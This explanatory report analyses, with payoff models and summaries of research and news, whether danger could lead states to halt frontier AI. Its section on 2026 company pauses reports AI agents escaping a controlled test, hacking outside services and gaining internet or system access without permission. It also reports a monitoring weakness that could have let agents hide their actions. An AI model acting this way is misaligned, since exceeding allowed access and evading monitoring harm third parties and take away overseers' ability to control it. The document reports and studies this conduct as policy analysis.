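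## The case that danger could bring an AI halt before surplus

A government could stop wanting more capable AI, even if it would be useful, because the next system might harm its own country. A system that its developers could not control might damage the state that built it as badly as any rival could. Stored plutonium poses no comparable threat because, although thieves might steal it and guarding it costs money, it does not act on its own.

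The value of another step in capability therefore has two parts. Let *G* be what the step gains a state, *p* the chance that it leads to a catastrophe, and *L* what the catastrophe would cost:

value of the next step = *G* − *p* × *L*

A surplus reduces *G*, as it did for American plutonium in the 1980s. Danger increases *p* × *L*, so the next step may not be worth taking even while *G* is still large. The nearest nuclear precedent is 1988, when unsafe American reactors shut down before officials had given up on making more plutonium. That danger came from the plants, which engineers could hope to repair or replace, whereas with AI the product itself may be dangerous.

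### How much danger would be enough?

Suppose each of two states would gain 10 from the next step and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. If both states go ahead, each expects 10 − 1,000*p*, where *p* is the total risk of catastrophe. If both stop, each gets 0, so a joint halt is better than a race when *p* is above 1 percent.

A state that stops alone gains less than it would if both stopped, because its rival carries on. Suppose stopping alone removes only 30 percent of the total risk and concedes an advantage worth 20. The state gives up 30 in total and avoids an expected loss of 300*p, so stopping alone is worthwhile only when the risk p is above 10 percent. Between 1 and 10 percent, both states would be better off if both stopped, but neither will stop while the other continues, so they need an agreement.

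States might still break the agreement. Suppose a state that secretly goes ahead gains the usual 10 plus a lead worth 20, and its programme alone carries the other 70 percent of the risk. Its expected payoff is 30 − 700*p*, which stays above zero until the risk, *p*, reaches about 4.3 percent. The table shows a state's expected payoff at three levels of risk.

| Total risk | Both go ahead | Both stop | It goes ahead alone | It stops alone |
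|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | −10 | 0 | 16 | −34 |
| 6 percent | −50 | 0 | −12 | −62 |
| 12 percent | −110 | 0 | −54 | −104 |

At 2 percent, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by cheating although both would prefer a joint halt to a race. At 6 percent, they face a trust dilemma, in which a state has no reason to cheat if it trusts its rival to stop, but would resume if it thought the rival had resumed. At 12 percent, each state stops regardless of what the other does.

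The thresholds depend on the value of the next step and the loss from a catastrophe. If the next step were worth 50, a joint halt would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5 percent, and a lone halt only if it were above about 23 percent. AI that becomes more useful without becoming more dangerous is therefore harder to stop. If a government instead valued the loss from a catastrophe at only 100, a joint halt would need a risk above 10 percent, and a lone halt would never be worthwhile.

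### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-known argument that danger should stop a race. Their paper, *The Manhattan Trap*, responds to proposals for an American crash programme to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Supporters of such a programme assume that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both points but argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

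The first is war. If ASI could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a rival about to lose the race might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. The leading state could avoid this risk only if its rival did not understand what was coming, could not see the project, or thought it could still win. But a rival that did not understand would not be racing, a project that large would be hard to hide, and a race close enough for the rival to expect to win would leave no time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

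The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if AI can provide a decisive advantage. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would leave researchers little time to work out how to control the system.

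The third danger is that whoever controlled the ASI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters. This gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter leaders who expect to hold that power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that ASI is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

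That result depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of disaster is enough to make a state hold back when its rival does. The 2 percent row in the table is a counterexample, because a joint halt beats a race but each state still does best by cheating. A state will hold back only if the risk is large compared with the prize, and many people who favour racing think the risk is small.

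They also describe a state that builds ASI despite knowing the danger. It estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one, which it considers equally bad. It goes ahead because building is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a rival system to below 10 percent would change its decision, so even an imperfect agreement could work.

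### Why the state that is behind is harder to persuade

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe must look before a state would pause. In their model, a state that races has a speed advantage but, if it wins, a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution. Let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. A state pauses when:

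if its rival pauses: *C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *q* − 1

if its rival races: *C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *q* − 1

*q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which the paper sets at 0.85. *B* is the speed gained by racing, equal to (1 − *s*) divided by a measure of how uncertain the technology is. The table gives the results for a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (0.1).

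| State | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 73 percent chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its rival, with a 27 percent chance | 2.8 | 13.4 |

The leader is easier to persuade to slow down because it will probably win even if both sides do, while its rival's best hope of catching up is to race recklessly. Cold War proposals fit this pattern, since the United States proposed a cutoff in fissile production while it was ahead and the Soviet Union refused. Recent statements about AI fit it badly, because Trump says the United States is ahead and has rejected a slowdown more bluntly than Beijing has.

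The model probably understates how much states would sacrifice by holding back. When both states pause in the model, one still eventually wins safely, so neither has to give up its chance of winning. An AI halt with no end date would require a larger sacrifice. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

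### What governments believe

These calculations depend on how much risk leaders perceive. A president who puts the risk of the next step at 0.1 percent expects to lose 1 and gain 10, so he would refuse even a joint halt that inspectors could verify perfectly. One such leader is enough to prevent an agreement. Trump has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and Beijing has warned about losing control of AI but has not accepted a slower pace.

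Experts are more worried, but their estimates are hard to apply. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But that risk covers the whole path to such systems. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over twenty steps, each step would carry about 0.5 percent, too little to justify even a joint halt in the example. The danger is more likely to lie in a few later steps, and nobody knows which ones.

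American officials could calculate a plutonium surplus from tonnes of material and planned warheads, even if they got the forecasts wrong. No comparable measure exists for the danger of an AI system that nobody has built yet, which is a practical disadvantage for halting AI.

Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and a declaration that 28 countries signed that year at a British summit on AI safety. But most of their evidence of government concern dates from 2023 and 2024, and signing the declaration required little sacrifice.

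Believing in the danger doesn't settle what to do about it either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. To justify a treaty, the book also has to show that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that it must come now, but it argues for both claims much less fully. A government could accept the warning and still prefer to tighten regulation or wait.

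### A draft agreement and how to check it

The most detailed plan for an AI halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risk of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using existing AI models, but the coalition would limit the training of new ones, possibly for decades.

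The limits depend on how many computing operations developers use to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No restriction |

The ban would cover many models well short of the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, so no developer could legally train a new model at that scale.

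To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, record new ones as factories made them, and monitor how owners used them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025. At half their top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 of these chips would take about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use for a banned run, although it could reach 10²² operations in about two weeks.

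Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a legal run just under the limit could match one that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. Eventually even home computers might be dangerous. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check compliance. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

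The plan is much more intrusive than the one Katzke and Futerman have in mind. They argue that satellites could easily spot the huge data centres an ASI project would need, and that states could protect military secrets by keeping training clusters away from military computers. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one, just as images of Emeishan don't show how highly its centrifuges enrich uranium. Scher and colleagues therefore think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Their 16-chip limit would presumably cover military computers too, and inspecting those would expose secrets, which is the obstacle Coe and Vaynman identified.

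Verification can be less reliable when the danger is greater. In the earlier example, a state facing a 5 percent risk should keep to a joint halt only if it is at least 75 percent confident that its rival is complying. At 6 percent risk it needs 50 percent confidence, and at 8 percent only about 19 percent. These figures support Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification need not be perfect.

If the risk is 2 percent, trust is not enough, because a state would gain by cheating even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Inspectors would have to catch the state before it finished. If discovery led both sides to resume the race, inspectors would need about a 62 percent chance of catching a cheater in time for cheating not to be worthwhile. Weak verification therefore does the most harm when governments think the danger is real but modest.

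Cheating on an AI halt could also benefit the cheater much sooner than cheating on a fissile cutoff. Hidden Soviet production at the rate the Perkins Panel feared would have taken years to erode the American lead, but one successful secret training run might give an AI cheater most of the advantage it wanted.

The halt would have to extend beyond the two leading states. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal limited to the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country did. An incomplete halt would have a fairly small effect on the decision, though. If a joint halt removed only 80 percent of the risk, the threshold in the example would rise from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, and a government's estimate of the danger could easily be wrong by far more than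 that.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their plan. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. But they warn that if governments wait, chips will spread, governments may build secret facilities, and new methods may need less hardware. An agreement could therefore be harder to verify by the time governments want one.

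### The company pauses of 2026

Danger interrupted frontier AI development in the summer and autumn of 2026, when two companies stopped some of their training after their systems broke into other people's computers or gained internet access without permission.

The first episode began in July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The pause covered the latest models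 the company intended to release.

Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what Anthropic stopped in response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused again. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

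| Pause | What stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for a large frontier run |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside security tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October, or 11 days |

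The 11-day figure comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

OpenAI reported that its pause delayed research, and it estimated that its new monitoring needed computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it monitored. More capable models were still valuable to both companies, so the pauses show that danger can interrupt work a company badly wants to continue.

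These pauses are weak evidence about states, because both companies were fixing a process they meant to restart. OpenAI kept doing smaller-scale training during its summer pause, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still intended to release Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that by 1 September the company considered its safeguards good enough and planned to release the model soon. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that it had wanted time to deploy monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

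The N Reactor's safety shutdown became permanent because the government decided it had enough plutonium. OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted better models and resumed most of the paused work within weeks.

The sacrifice was also small for a race between states, since a two-week delay is far shorter than the estimated American lead over China. A company whose software breaks into a stranger's network also has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, while governments worry chiefly that a rival state will get ahead. No government ordered these pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

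A better test case would be a government that ordered all its developers to stop, with no date for resuming, while it still believed the next model would be valuable.

### From company pauses to pacing

Anthropic says a company can decide on its own to put safety before speed, but "pacing" the whole field requires coordination between governments and companies. In August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Legality matters because competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

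Amodei set out a fuller proposal on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

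Pacing would fall short of an AI halt, since developers would still build more capable systems, but later. It could, however, give governments time to learn how dangerous those systems were, and evaluators inside the companies could become the start of an inspection system. A recent review shows both the value and the limits of that access. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Beijing would have even less reason to accept such a claim from an American company without verification.

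### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. The two governments' announcements of the dialogue and the incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, and neither mentions a limit on development.

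The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. It is unclear whether officials held the round of the dialogue planned for November.

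Talks like these could still affect the calculation. If an AI agent from one country accidentally shut down a hospital in the other, a quick explanation might stop the second country from treating it as an attack. Regular accident reports would also give both governments similar evidence about the danger, and a joint halt requires both to think it is serious. But reporting an accident reveals much less than opening a data centre to inspectors, so neither side could learn from these reports whether the other had stopped training.

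VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two governments allow at present. He said that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
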